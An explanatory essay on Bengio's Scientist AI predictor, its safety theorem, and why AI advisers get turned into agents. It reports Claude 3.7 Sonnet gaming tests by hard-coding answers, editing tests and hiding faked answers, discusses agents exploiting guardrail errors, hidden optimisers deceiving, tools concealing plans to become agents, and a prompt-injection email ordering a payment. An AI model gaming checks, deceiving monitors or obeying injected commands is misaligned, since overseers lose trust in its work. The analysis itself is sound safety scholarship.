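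Bengio told 80,000 Hours that verified facts matter to the design mainly because they teach the network a form of words for asking about the world. Mathematical proofs and program outputs supply plenty of examples, but the network must then use the same wording for psychology or politics, where it will have seen almost no verified facts. Bengio and colleagues expect this to work because a fact can explain what many people say in many contexts. If a compound lowers blood pressure, that one fact explains trial reports, package leaflets and patients' accounts, whereas treating them only as things people said requires a separate explanation for each. This is plausible, but they class it as an assumption and propose ways to test it, such as pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask what is true or what someone would say.

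Asked after a talk in November 2025 which part might prove hardest, Bengio said that the meaning of the statements the network uses in its explanations might drift (Bengio 2025, *Disentangling Agency &amp; Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*). For example, "this treatment is safe" could come to mean "experts would call this treatment safe". The two differ only when the experts are wrong, which is rare in the training data. Bengio and colleagues reply that a distorted meaning would fit the surrounding evidence worse, because the same statement also has to fit paraphrases, measurements and contradictions. That reply is least convincing when the experts' mistake has left few traces in the data, which is when people would most need the predictor.

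Wiblin also raised the concern that the network might fail to apply the factual form to new subjects and always answer "I don't know." Bengio replied that it would give a middling probability with a wide confidence interval, which is better than false confidence on serious safety questions. He is right about safety, but a predictor that is unsure about everything would be useless.

The rewriting might also protect users against malicious instructions hidden in documents. If an email in the bookkeeper's inbox contained a command for the system to ignore its instructions and pay a new account, the pipeline would record only that someone had written the command. Bengio and colleagues expect partial protection at best, because an attacker could target the rewriting software or plant false material throughout the training data.

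### Training that ignores consequences

Under consequence-invariant training, developers must not reward, rank or select a predictor based on the effects of its deployed answers, whether those effects are actual, predicted or desired. The predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. For example, training may penalise it for forecasting a bank run inaccurately, but not for causing one.

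This restricts developers as well as algorithms. Developers can't save several versions of the predictor and keep the one with the best live record, because such selection tends to favour steering. To learn from events after deployment, they have to add those events to the dataset as ordinary records and start another training run. This is a serious commercial constraint, since companies normally improve a product by watching how well it works for customers.

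Self-fulfilling forecasts need separate handling. The predictor estimates what would happen if the system released a given number, and the scaffold chooses among the numbers that would come true, using written criteria that people can audit. In the example of the newspaper and the bank, one criterion could be to prefer the forecast with the lower risk of a run. Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions was still an open problem.

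Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance formally, as a kind of symmetry. One of their examples amounts to a counter on a number line, starting at zero. At each step the predictor outputs a probability that the counter will move right, and any output from 25% to 75% becomes the true probability. A predictor steering the counter towards 10 would output 75% whenever the counter was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above. Nothing in the set-up distinguishes left from right, so a consequence-invariant predictor has to treat the two directions alike. If it outputs 75% at position 3, it has to output 25% at position −3. The steering predictor outputs 75% at both positions, so it isn't consequence-invariant.

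The test misses some kinds of steering. A predictor that always pulled the counter back to zero would pass because it would treat left and right alike. Most real events also have less obvious symmetries than a number line, and Bengio and colleagues don't work out how far the protection extends. They impose the symmetry on the training process and admit that the symmetry is hard to certify by looking at a predictor's answers.

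### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

Training that never rewards steering could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The paper's central theorem limits the probability of this at every step of training:

Pr(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Designers specify a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a fixed amount, compared with a system that never answers. The theorem sorts all possible predictors into bands by training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior.

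- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, before training, when the network's weights are random.
- C_bad is the most by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors in any band.

If R_shell is one in 10 billion and C_bad is 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in 10 million. These numbers are invented, because Bengio and colleagues measure neither factor and say that neither is directly computable in practice. If C_bad were 10 billion instead, the limit would be 100%, so the theorem would give no assurance of safety.

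The proof is short. By the definitions of the two factors, the dangerous share of any band after training can't exceed C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is a weighted average across the bands, so it can't exceed that product either. The hard part is showing that the product is small.

The argument that R_shell is small starts from the premise that serious harm takes a lot of coordination. In his 2025 talk, Bengio compared causing such harm to winning at Go. If only one move in 100 is good and winning takes about 100 good moves, random play wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. Go programs can win because they are trained with a reward for winning, a kind of reward that consequence-invariant training leaves out.

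Bengio and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a predictor used as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to severely harm 100 initially healthy users, the guardrail might have to let through 100 harmful messages to each of them. If each of these 10,000 errors had an independent 1% chance, the chance of making them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues stress that the figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. A neural network's errors are certainly not independent. A single mistaken generalisation, such as that encouraging messages are harmless, could produce all 10,000 errors at once, and its probability might be much closer to 1% than to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They require training to include enough safety questions, so such a broad mistake should raise the loss and training should push against it. This helps, but it is a separate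 argument from the claim that dangerous predictors are rare.

An appendix replaces the assumption that errors are independent with a geometric one, that the predictor's errors point in a random direction. If a predictor answers a million questions, of which 100 are critical to preventing the harm, those 100 would then account for one ten-thousandth of the total squared error on average. By the appendix's formula, the chance that they account for a tenth of it is below 10⁻¹²⁹⁰⁰⁰. According to the appendix, though, this chance can be far higher if the harmful errors lie in directions along which networks can vary widely without much change in their loss. Geometry alone can't establish whether they do in real networks.

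R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and the bands that matter contain very accurate predictors. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the system is protected against anything a randomly initialised network couldn't do without incredible luck. Nearly all random networks are harmless because they are useless, which doesn't show that R_shell is small. Random weights almost never produce a very accurate predictor, so nobody can measure R_shell by drawing a large sample and counting the dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching narrow bands for dangerous predictors, which could refute a claim that R_shell is small but couldn't confirm it.

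They also offer a simpler result for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. With unlimited training, the predictor approaches the posterior, so the guarded system becomes as safe as one that uses the exact posterior, though real training stops well short of that limit.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers only a predictor that comes out of training with harmful tendencies of its own. LawZero acknowledges this in its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), and describes its case as a formal argument that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

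The argument covers only harm that requires many coordinated errors, or very large ones. It does not cover a disaster caused by a single wrong answer, or mistakes caused by too little data or computing. The theorem also defines danger using the posterior's own estimates, which could be wrong. A perfect predictor trained on the medical evidence of 1957 might well have predicted that thalidomide was safe, because the evidence that the drug caused birth defects came later. That predictor would not have counted as dangerous under the theorem.

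Misuse is also out of scope. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest restricting access and letting the public ask only factual questions, not questions about how people would act, such as what an expert chemist would do to make LSD. A second copy of the predictor would screen out other questions whose answers are likely to cause harm.

The theorem also does not show that the guardrail's threshold is strict enough. Suppose each answer raises the log-odds of some harm by 0.05, which is below a threshold of 0.1. If the increases simply add up, 100 such answers raise the log-odds by 5 and multiply the odds by about 148. The chance of harm could then rise from one in 10,000 to about 1.5%, although every answer passed the check. Bengio and colleagues recognise this gap and suggest a budget for the total risk, but leave the details to future work.

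They also assume that nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer the result. The theorem does not cover agents built on the predictor or multiple interacting predictors. The second exclusion matters because LawZero proposes to have one copy of the predictor check another.

### A hidden optimiser, and knowledge without words

Researchers have worried since at least 2019 that a network trained for one purpose may come to contain an optimiser with a different purpose. Planning would help a predictor because the people it predicts make plans. Part of the network could learn to plan and then pursue its own aim, while the network still gives excellent answers almost all the time.

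Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor which exactly matched the posterior could not pursue such an aim. Before then, a hidden optimiser would either appear in the Explainer's written reasons, where people could find it, or have to distort many safety estimates in a coordinated way. The theorem's conclusion that such distortion is unlikely holds only if C_bad is small, and the possibility of a hidden optimiser is itself a reason to doubt that it is. If the ability to plan makes a network both more accurate and more capable of coordinated deception, training for accuracy could favour dangerous predictors without ever rewarding harm. Bengio and colleagues allow for accidental correlations of this kind, and propose checking whether anything the training algorithm responds to can be used to predict which networks are dangerous.

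A related problem, *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), is how to get a network to report what it has learned when the training data contain only what people say. Scientist AI partly addresses this by making the network reason in sentences. The network assigns a probability to each sentence in an explanation, and these probabilities determine the final answer. Training penalises probabilities that contradict each other, so it also penalises a plausible explanation that doesn't support its conclusion.

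The network may still contain information that never appears in its answers. Bengio argued in a 2025 talk that this is tolerable because, with enough data and computing, the predictor's confident answers will be true, even if it sometimes fails to report something it could have worked out. A guardrail can block when the predictor is uncertain, so missing knowledge would make the system less useful without making it dangerous.

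This works only if the predictor's confidence is reliable. Bengio and colleagues prove that, if the predictor converges on the posterior, unjustified confidence becomes rare across the questions it typically gets. It may remain overconfident on unusual questions, and an attacker would search for those.

### Whether a predictor can compete

A system that only predicts might lose out to systems that run experiments and learn from their mistakes. Bengio and colleagues answer that a scaffold can search databases or run simulations for the predictor and give it the results as further context. The predictor can also help scientists choose between experiments by estimating how much each would reveal, and this gives it no incentive to have any of them carried out. Fornasiere and colleagues write that if two theories fit the data equally well, the system averages over both and has no drive to find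 out which is correct.

Wiblin doubted that this would produce practical skill. He pointed out that a year or two earlier, models with enormous knowledge still struggled to navigate a web page, and companies fixed this with a lot of extra training. Bengio answered that the predictor could learn from recordings of what other agents did and what happened next. That would probably teach it a good deal, but somebody else would have to build the agents and let them make mistakes.

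Bengio expects Scientist AI to be more capable than current models of the same size, because it has to reason in steps that it can check. Wiblin asked why, in that case, companies weren't investing in it. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to their current methods. Both explanations may be true, but neither is evidence that the system would be more capable.

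That evidence would have to come from experiments, and the 2026 paper reports none. Bengio described two kinds of experiment that LawZero wants to run. In the first, it would train models with fewer than about 10 billion weights from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the second, it would continue training an existing model with the new method and see whether deception falls as training goes on. The second is much cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantee, which requires starting from random weights. LawZero had already found that further training on almost anything lowered the benchmark scores of most openly available models it tried, which makes it hard to tell whether the new method reduces ability. Bengio took the lower scores as a sign that the models' developers had trained them to do well on those benchmarks.

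He said that LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and hoped for hundreds of millions from governments, which he thought was enough for a proof of concept. Training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions.

### From guardrail to agent

LawZero's first planned use for the predictor is as a guardrail for other companies' agents. An agent proposes an action, the predictor estimates the chance of harm, and the scaffold blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Bengio considers today's monitors inadequate because small classifiers can miss the tricks of a more capable agent, and a large language model used as a monitor may have hidden goals of its own. Wiblin estimated that training a predictor as capable as the agent would double the computing required. Bengio called this roughly right, though he thinks a specialised guardrail could need less.

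Installing such a guardrail already connects the predictor, because its estimates determine what happens without a person reading them. The connection is narrow, since the guardrail can only block actions, but a mistaken block can do damage, for example by stopping a car from swerving around a child. Bengio accepts that the guardrail makes an agentic choice, with the single goal of avoiding dangerous actions.

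Bengio's next step is to build an agent out of the predictor. The agent would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then choose what to do based on those estimates. Wiblin remembered people criticising the plan because an oracle would be so easy to turn into an agent. Bengio now presents this conversion as part of the plan, and says he used to overemphasise the non-agentic side when he explained it.

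The main danger Bengio sees is that the part of the system that chooses actions will learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful action in 1,000. An agent that tries 10,000 harmful variations will find about 10 that pass, and if those also achieve its goal best, it will choose one of them. Bengio therefore wants a single network to serve as both agent and guardrail, trained so that the agent avoids actions for which the guardrail's estimates are uncertain. He told 80,000 Hours that similar mathematics would give the agent similar guarantees. The 2026 paper doesn't prove this, and it warns that training the predictor through its own interactions and their results would bring back the pressure to steer that the design is meant to remove.

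Bengio also said that someone could remove the guardrail or tell the AI to fend for itself, which is one reason he wants international agreements as well as technical safety. The paper's abstract states that its guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system", and LawZero's announcement says that the organisation is now working on agentic extensions.

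## How an adviser becomes an agent and why people make it one

LawZero wants mathematical guarantees before it turns its predictor into an agent. Anyone else can turn an ordinary language model into one with a short program that does the following:

1. Send the model the goal, a list of the actions it may choose from and a record of everything so far, and ask for the next step.
2. Find the action in the model's reply and run it.
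3. Add the result to the record.
4. Start again, unless the model has replied that the task is finished or the program has reached its limit on steps.

A model that only produces text can still buy a train ticket if a program carries out the instructions in its replies. Suppose a traveller in Leeds wants a train that reaches London before ten on Tuesday the 13th and costs less than £80. The model's first reply is a request for a timetable search, which the program runs, adding three trains to the record. The second is a request for the fares, which are £94, £71 and £88. The third is an instruction to book the £71 train, but the website returns an error because the session has expired. The model then requests a new search, which finds the same train, and instructs the program to pay with the traveller's stored card.

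Without the program, the same model would have recommended the £71 train and stopped. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, quotes a passage in which Karnofsky reduced the difference between a tool and an agent to one final instruction, either to summarise the best action or to execute it. This reassured him because programmers who can separate that instruction from the rest can always choose the summary. But the same separation lets anyone who has the tool make it execute the action just as easily.

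### What changes when the loop closes

Suppose the model had confused the 13th with the 20th. An adviser's reply would have shown the date, and the traveller would probably have noticed before paying. In the loop, every later step would work, but for the wrong day, and nothing the website returned would reveal the mistake. When the session expired, by contrast, the error message went into the record and the model could respond to it. A loop can fix errors that show up in its results, but later steps build on the ones that don't. If each step has an independent 1% chance of an error that never gets fixed, a 20-step task succeeds 82% of the time and a 100-step task only 37%.

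Mistakes can also compound in systems that learned purely by imitating people, because one mistake can put the system in a situation that no person in the training data faced, where it is more likely to make another. Gwern cites a 2010 result that the total error can grow with the square of the number of steps.

The traveller could read the record as it grows, but she used the loop to avoid doing that. Five steps are easy to follow, but a programming task may take hundreds, and a person who approves each one ends up doing little except clicking.

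Closing the loop also makes it convenient to train the model on results. The program can check whether the task ended in a valid ticket, so a developer can run thousands of bookings and reinforce whatever steps led to success. The model then learns to get results, including by means that nobody wanted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic reported that this model sometimes made programs pass their tests by returning the expected answers directly, or by changing the tests. Some users said it hid the faked answers in other files.

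*If Anyone Builds It* concludes that models become more driven, and more like agents, as developers train them to be more effective. The example shows that training on results can reward cheating when the tests are imperfect. It is from early 2025, and developers can write better tests, so it doesn't show that every later model cheats.

Developers can reward an AI system for the results of its advice without connecting it to actuators. YouTube's recommender only displays videos, and viewers choose what to watch. Gwern reports that YouTube's engineers replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning, which took account of what viewers did later. One of the engineers said in 2019 that this was the site's largest improvement from a single launch in two years, and that the system could now lead users "toward a different state". Connecting a system gives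 developers many more results to train on.

### When the best plan is to connect the planner

Stuart Armstrong argued in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool might recommend that people make it an agent. If someone asks a capable tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available, the tool itself is one of those resources, and it may be cleverer and faster than anyone on the staff. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to make the tool an agent with that goal, and the argument gets stronger as the tool gets more capable.

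This need not be explicit in the plan. The plan could involve staff copying the tool's software into another product that acts, or consulting the tool so often and following its advice so faithfully that it is an agent in practice. Armstrong adds that a tool with the wrong preferences might hide this part of the plan.

Several readers objected in the comments. One said that a tool is passive and stops when it has done what it was asked, so a tool told to make a million paperclips and stop wouldn't turn itself into something that never stops. Armstrong replied that a tool that stops as soon as it has given its plan can still give a plan that makes it an agent. The same reader answered that Google Maps doesn't give the route to Timbuktu when asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells. Another complained that Armstrong was speculating about undefined systems, and that future tools would probably be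 developed from earlier ones that had never become agents. Armstrong granted that he could only demonstrate the effect in a toy setting, and that it was an open question how far it generalises.

The title misleads a little, because the argument works best for a tool that wants nothing. If the bookkeeper asks the tool how her firm could spend fewer hours on invoices, "let me pay the small ones" may be an honest answer, and a consultant with no stake might suggest the same. Karnofsky's display lets the bookkeeper read the suggestion and refuse it. Concealment would require something more, such as a preference the model picked up in training, or a plan so long that she doesn't notice it ends with the model in charge of payments.

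A third commenter asked how anyone would keep people from gradually making a tool more of an agent when each step seems like a good idea at the time. This route seems more likely, because users already want to avoid tasks like copying account numbers by hand and don't need a superhuman planner to persuade them.

### What it costs to keep a person in the loop

Gwern's essay argues that agents are worth more than tools because they act, and that agents are also more intelligent. The first claim rests on what people want. For example, a driver wants to reach her destination, and good directions are only a means to it.

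It also rests on *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when one step gets faster. If a person takes up a share h of the total time, removing her entirely multiplies the speed by at most

1 / (1 − h)

Gwern gives the example of a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay. Removing her would double the program's speed, and if she stays, no improvement to the software can more than double it. The case for removing her gets stronger as the software improves. Suppose the bookkeeper needs five minutes to check a transfer. If the model also takes five minutes to prepare one, removing her check doubles the speed, but if the model takes ten seconds, removing it makes the process 31 times as fast.

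Genewein and colleagues expect the same pressure across the economy. If cheap AI does most cognitive work, the tasks that still require people become bottlenecks, which raises the pressure to automate them too.

Human involvement may eventually make the results worse as well as slower. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose between the machines' suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games. Chess is unusually favourable to the machine, though, because the rules never change and everyone agrees on what winning is.

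By the same formula, an adviser is only slightly slower than an agent when carrying out a decision takes much longer than making it. If a chemist spends a day deciding which of a model's suggested drugs to test and the trial takes two years, letting the model decide instead would save about 0.1% of the time. A person slows things down most when decisions are frequent, fast and individually small, which is truer of the bookkeeper's invoices than of the large plans that worried Yudkowsky.

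The gains companies now get from agents are less clear. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026. The survey defined agents as systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by themselves. Among organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at about 22%.

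Yet the share of respondents who attributed any effect on operating profit to AI was 37%, about the same as in 2025. If agents quickly and reliably made money for firms that had seen no profit from AI before, that share should have risen. Agents could still be profitable, because the question covers all uses of AI and doesn't capture larger gains at companies that already had one, and a new system may take more than a year to pay for itself.

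About 6% of survey respondents reported both significant value from AI and an effect of at least 5% on operating profit. In most business functions, their organisations were more than three times as likely as others to be scaling agents. This only weakly supports Gwern's argument, because only 92 respondents were in this group. Their organisations also spend more on AI, use more chatbots and redesign their work more often, so the survey can't show how much of the profit came from letting systems act.

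The figures show that companies don't wait for proof of profit before connecting AI systems. Sixty per cent of respondents expect their organisations to spend more on AI next year, even though one in five say operating costs already limit how much they use it.

### Whether acting makes a system more capable

Gwern's second claim is more surprising because it applies even to systems that only answer questions. A system that chooses what to compute and what to learn from should give better answers than one that doesn't. Gwern finds such choices at every level. A network can select which parts of an input to attend to and how long to keep working on a hard question. During training, it can pick the examples it will learn most from.

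Choosing each test based on earlier results can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a chemist wants to find, to within a degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 °C at which a compound breaks down. Testing at random temperatures would take on the order of a thousand attempts. If the chemist instead tests the midpoint of the remaining range each time, ten tests are enough.

Gwern also offers a short proof that agents can't perform worse than tools. An agent can always decline to act, which makes it equivalent to a tool, and it does better when acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough data to learn when not to act. Performance here also means success at the goal the agent was given, so the proof doesn't address the concern that this goal is slightly wrong.

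Recent progress supports much of this. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, reached professional level by learning to predict human moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself. Language models have followed a similar course. For example, they needed extra training before they could navigate web pages. Genewein and colleagues suggest that developers running short of good text may get past the shortage by training on data that agents generate through their own interactions, in simulation and in the real world. One achievement they list for 2026 is moving Bun, a 500,000-line piece of software, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. This would have taken far longer with a model that could only recommend changes, because a person would have had to run each version and type in the errors.

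But a system can choose what to compute without having actuators. AlphaGo played itself inside a computer, where its moves affected nothing else. A chemist can run the ten temperature tests herself, with the system telling her which one to try next, and learn the answer in just as few tests. The same list from Genewein and colleagues includes hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs written in a form that a simple program can check. To produce these, a system may need to control its own work and run a proof checker, but it doesn't need access to anyone's bank account.

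Gwern's second claim is therefore a strong argument for training systems as agents but a weaker one for deploying them that way. A developer could let a model practise in closed simulations and then sell it purely as an adviser. However, simulation may be a poor substitute for skills that depend on real-world data, such as handling customers or laboratory equipment.

The drawback of this compromise is that a model that learned by pursuing goals in simulation may still be goal-directed when it only answers questions. The training that made it capable enough to give useful advice would then also make its motives harder to trust.

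### Reasons besides efficiency

Sotala lists several reasons for releasing a confined AI, starting with profit under competitive pressure. He expected large, established companies to hold back because a malfunction would be dangerous, while startups gambled on autonomy to overtake them. The McKinsey survey found the reverse, with large organisations scaling agents almost twice as often as smaller ones. Most smaller organisations aren't startups, so this is only a rough test of his prediction. Large companies have more to lose from a malfunction, but apparently they also have more repetitive work to automate and more engineers to automate it.

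The possibility of enormous losses doesn't always deter companies either. Sotala gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 2012 because of a software glitch. Financial firms kept trusting algorithms with large sums, because a firm that had a person approve every trade would have been too slow to compete.

His second reason is ethical. If people come to believe that an AI has moral rights, some will think it wrong to confine it, and its designer might see it as something like a child that deserves to make its own way. An argument about invoices wouldn't persuade them. Evidence that the system is dangerous wouldn't either, since societies don't usually lock people up just because they might do harm.

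People may also release a system out of desperation. James Miller pointed out in 2012 that someone close to death, or on the losing side of a war, might rationally free even a dangerous AI if they cared mostly about their own survival. For them, a small chance of rescue is better than none. Failing companies have a milder form of the same incentive. If the bookkeeper's firm will be insolvent in a month anyway, its owners have little more to lose should the model empty the account, and the rest of the loss falls on the suppliers.

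In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala later added criminals and terrorists, who might release a system because it is dangerous. He also split the remaining reason, confidence that the AI is safe, into the belief that it is too weak to do serious harm and the belief that its values are good.

The belief that a system is too weak to be dangerous has probably led to far more connections than the belief that it has good values. Sotala noted in his earlier post that researchers had connected many systems directly to the internet because they reasonably thought them nowhere near general intelligence. Nobody had to argue for releasing these systems, since nobody had confined them. The belief that a system is weak stops being justified as models improve, but the connections remain unless someone removes them. The belief that a system has good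 values is more deliberate and would take much more evidence to justify.

Profit, convenience and desperation are motives for connecting a system, whereas confidence that it is safe removes the main objection. Because the motives exist from the first day, there may be no further debate about connecting the system once its developers believe it is safe.

### A race in which caution loses

Competition can lead developers to connect systems they don't believe are safe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. The model covers safety precautions in general, but one precaution is to keep people between a system and its effects, and dropping it saves time.

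Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams, so at e = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

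Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all start at the same safety level. A team that lowers s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. No team wants to change its safety level when the two are equal, which happens at

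s = μ / (en)

If this comes to 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). The table gives the results for μ = 1, along with results for a version in which every team knows the others' capabilities.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capabilities | Risk if everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
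| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them increase the risk, as one would expect. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that more information does too. When everyone can see the gap between the two best teams, the leader can be careful and still win only if the gap is large, so in a close race it drops nearly all its precautions. AI developers publish their benchmark scores, so their situation is closer to the one in the right-hand column.

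Nobody can measure μ or e for real companies, so these percentages aren't forecasts. The model also covers only a single race, with one winner and no customers. In 2026 several developers sell similar systems and take turns in the lead, so falling a month behind does a developer much less harm than losing everything. The risk also falls, sometimes to zero, if capability matters much more than cutting corners (a high μ).

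*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which greater fear of a catastrophe gives developers a stronger reason to race, as long as each believes that its own system would be safer than its rival's. Developers can easily believe this about their own systems, even though two rivals can't both be right.

Agreements may be more stable than these models suggest. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers two states that have agreed not to race. It assumes that breaking the agreement brings at least a 10% chance of catastrophe and that winning is worth at most 1.5 times as much as cooperating. If losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, a state gains by breaking the agreement only if 0.9 × 1.5 × its chance of winning is more than 1, the value of cooperating. It would need to be at least 74% sure of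 winning, and two rivals can't both have good grounds for that. The result depends heavily on these values. If winning were worth three times as much as cooperating, a 37% chance would be enough, and both sides might reasonably claim that. The result also assumes that states take the 10% seriously, which a government convinced of its own system's safety would not.

### Ten careful developers

Nobody has to race or be greedy for an unsafe connection to happen. Suppose connecting a certain kind of adviser would in fact be harmful, and ten developers each study the question honestly. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe, and any developer that reaches this conclusion connects its system. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one connects is

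1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

With 20 developers, the chance that at least one errs would be 88%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, derive the general formula for this chance, 1 − (1 − p)^N, where N people each err with probability p. One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, which many others could have done but hadn't. He reportedly thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but they became the country's most reviled pest.

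Here the most optimistic member of the group decides, although a majority is usually wiser than its individual members. With the same ten developers, the chance that a majority of six or more is wrong is only about 0.015%.

Real developers don't err independently. They use similar training methods, read the same research and may rely on the same tests, so a flaw that fools one can fool the others. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, simulate a similar problem, in which a user asks several AI systems the same question and their errors are related. Their method, a one-factor Gaussian copula, treats each judge's error as partly shared and partly its own. Applied to the ten developers, each still wrong 10% of the time, it gives these results:

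| Correlation between any two developers' errors | At least one is wrong | Six or more are wrong | All ten are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 0.015% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.5 | 40% | 3.6% | 0.16% |
| 0.9 | 21% | 8.4% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

When developers' errors are more correlated, they judge more alike, so one developer is less likely to make a mistaken connection alone, but their agreement is also less reassuring. Sasahara and colleagues make this point about AI advisers, whose users can't tell whether a unanimous panel is right or wrong. If all ten developers declare connection safe, a shared mistake is almost impossible when their errors are independent, but happens in about one in 600 cases when the correlation is 0.5.

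Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should be more cautious about acting, even if they can't talk to one another. Each should imagine being the only one who wants to go ahead, and consider what the others' reluctance implies about their own judgment. In their example, the true value of an action and the error in each person's estimate of it both have a standard deviation of 1. In a group of two, each person should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and in a group of four, only if it is above 1. For someone deciding alone, any positive estimate would be enough.

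The 65% is a chance of harm only because connection is assumed to be harmful in the example. When an action is beneficial, needing only one optimist is an advantage. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record doesn't clearly support their principle. Many useful inventions came from people who ignored a sceptical majority. The case for conformity is strongest where one mistake is irreversible and affects everyone. A firm that wrongly trusts a model with its invoices mostly harms itself and its suppliers, and other firms can learn from its mistake.

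The sum covers only one decision, but developers face a new one with each model. If connecting one model turns out to be safe, they are likely to be less careful about connecting the next.

### The case that people will leave advisers alone

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes general intelligence as a comprehensive set of AI services. According to Gwern's summary, Drexler accepts that agency has benefits but argues that tools for narrow domains will win out economically. A firm might then have one system that reads invoices and another that forecasts cash, but no single system that runs the business.

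Bostrom had already objected in *Superintelligence* that an economy contains too many tasks, which change too quickly, for anyone to write special software for each. The market so far supports his objection, since the same few general models power most of the leading agents. But Drexler could still be right about how AI systems are used, even if he was wrong about how they would be built, because a firm that gives a general model access only to its invoice folder is using it as a narrow service.

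Advice alone may also provide much of AI's value. In the McKinsey survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations were scaling chatbots, more than twice the share for agents. Eight in ten of those who use AI in their own work said it makes them more productive, and about half said it helps them make better decisions. Some of them were using agents, and people are poor judges of their own productivity, so these figures don't show how much advice is worth by itself. But they suggest that many people find AI useful while still making the decisions themselves.

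Liability could also make firms slower to let the model make payments by itself. If the bookkeeper approves a bad payment, it's clear who made the mistake. If the model makes the payment by itself, the firm, the software seller and the model's developer may each blame the others, so a cautious firm or its insurer might prefer to keep a person's name on every transfer. That is more likely to preserve the bookkeeper's job than to ensure she uses her judgment, because a firm can satisfy its insurer with someone who approves 400 payments a day without reading them.

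The most successful companies seem to choose something in between. Tinkoff and colleagues report that the companies they class as high performers are scaling agents much faster than everyone else, but also name human-in-the-loop design among the practices that set them apart. These companies decide in advance which outputs a person has to check. The bookkeeper, for example, could let the model pay regular suppliers by itself but have it send her any invoice with a new account number.

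## How developers connected language models, 2020 to 2026

Customers were among the first people to connect a language model to a computer. In June 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3 as an online service that received text and returned text. According to one later recollection, a user connected it to a command line within weeks and tried to make it run on its own. The user needed only an account and a short program, and nobody had to establish that this was safe. GPT-3 was too unreliable to get very far.

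OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly given reasons for the tools they later built themselves, though these may not be the reasons that persuaded them. Developers also seldom announce a decision not to connect a model, so the public record probably makes them look more willing to connect models than they are. The record still shows when the two companies took each step and how they defended it.

### A browser that could only read

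In 2021 OpenAI trained WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that looked things up before answering. It used a text-only browser in which it could send queries to Bing and follow existing links, but couldn't fill in forms (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, *WebGPT*, 2021).

People graded WebGPT's answers with the help of the references it collected, so a model able to submit web forms could have edited Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference and then cited it. If the model had done this by chance during training, reinforcement learning would probably have made it do so more often.

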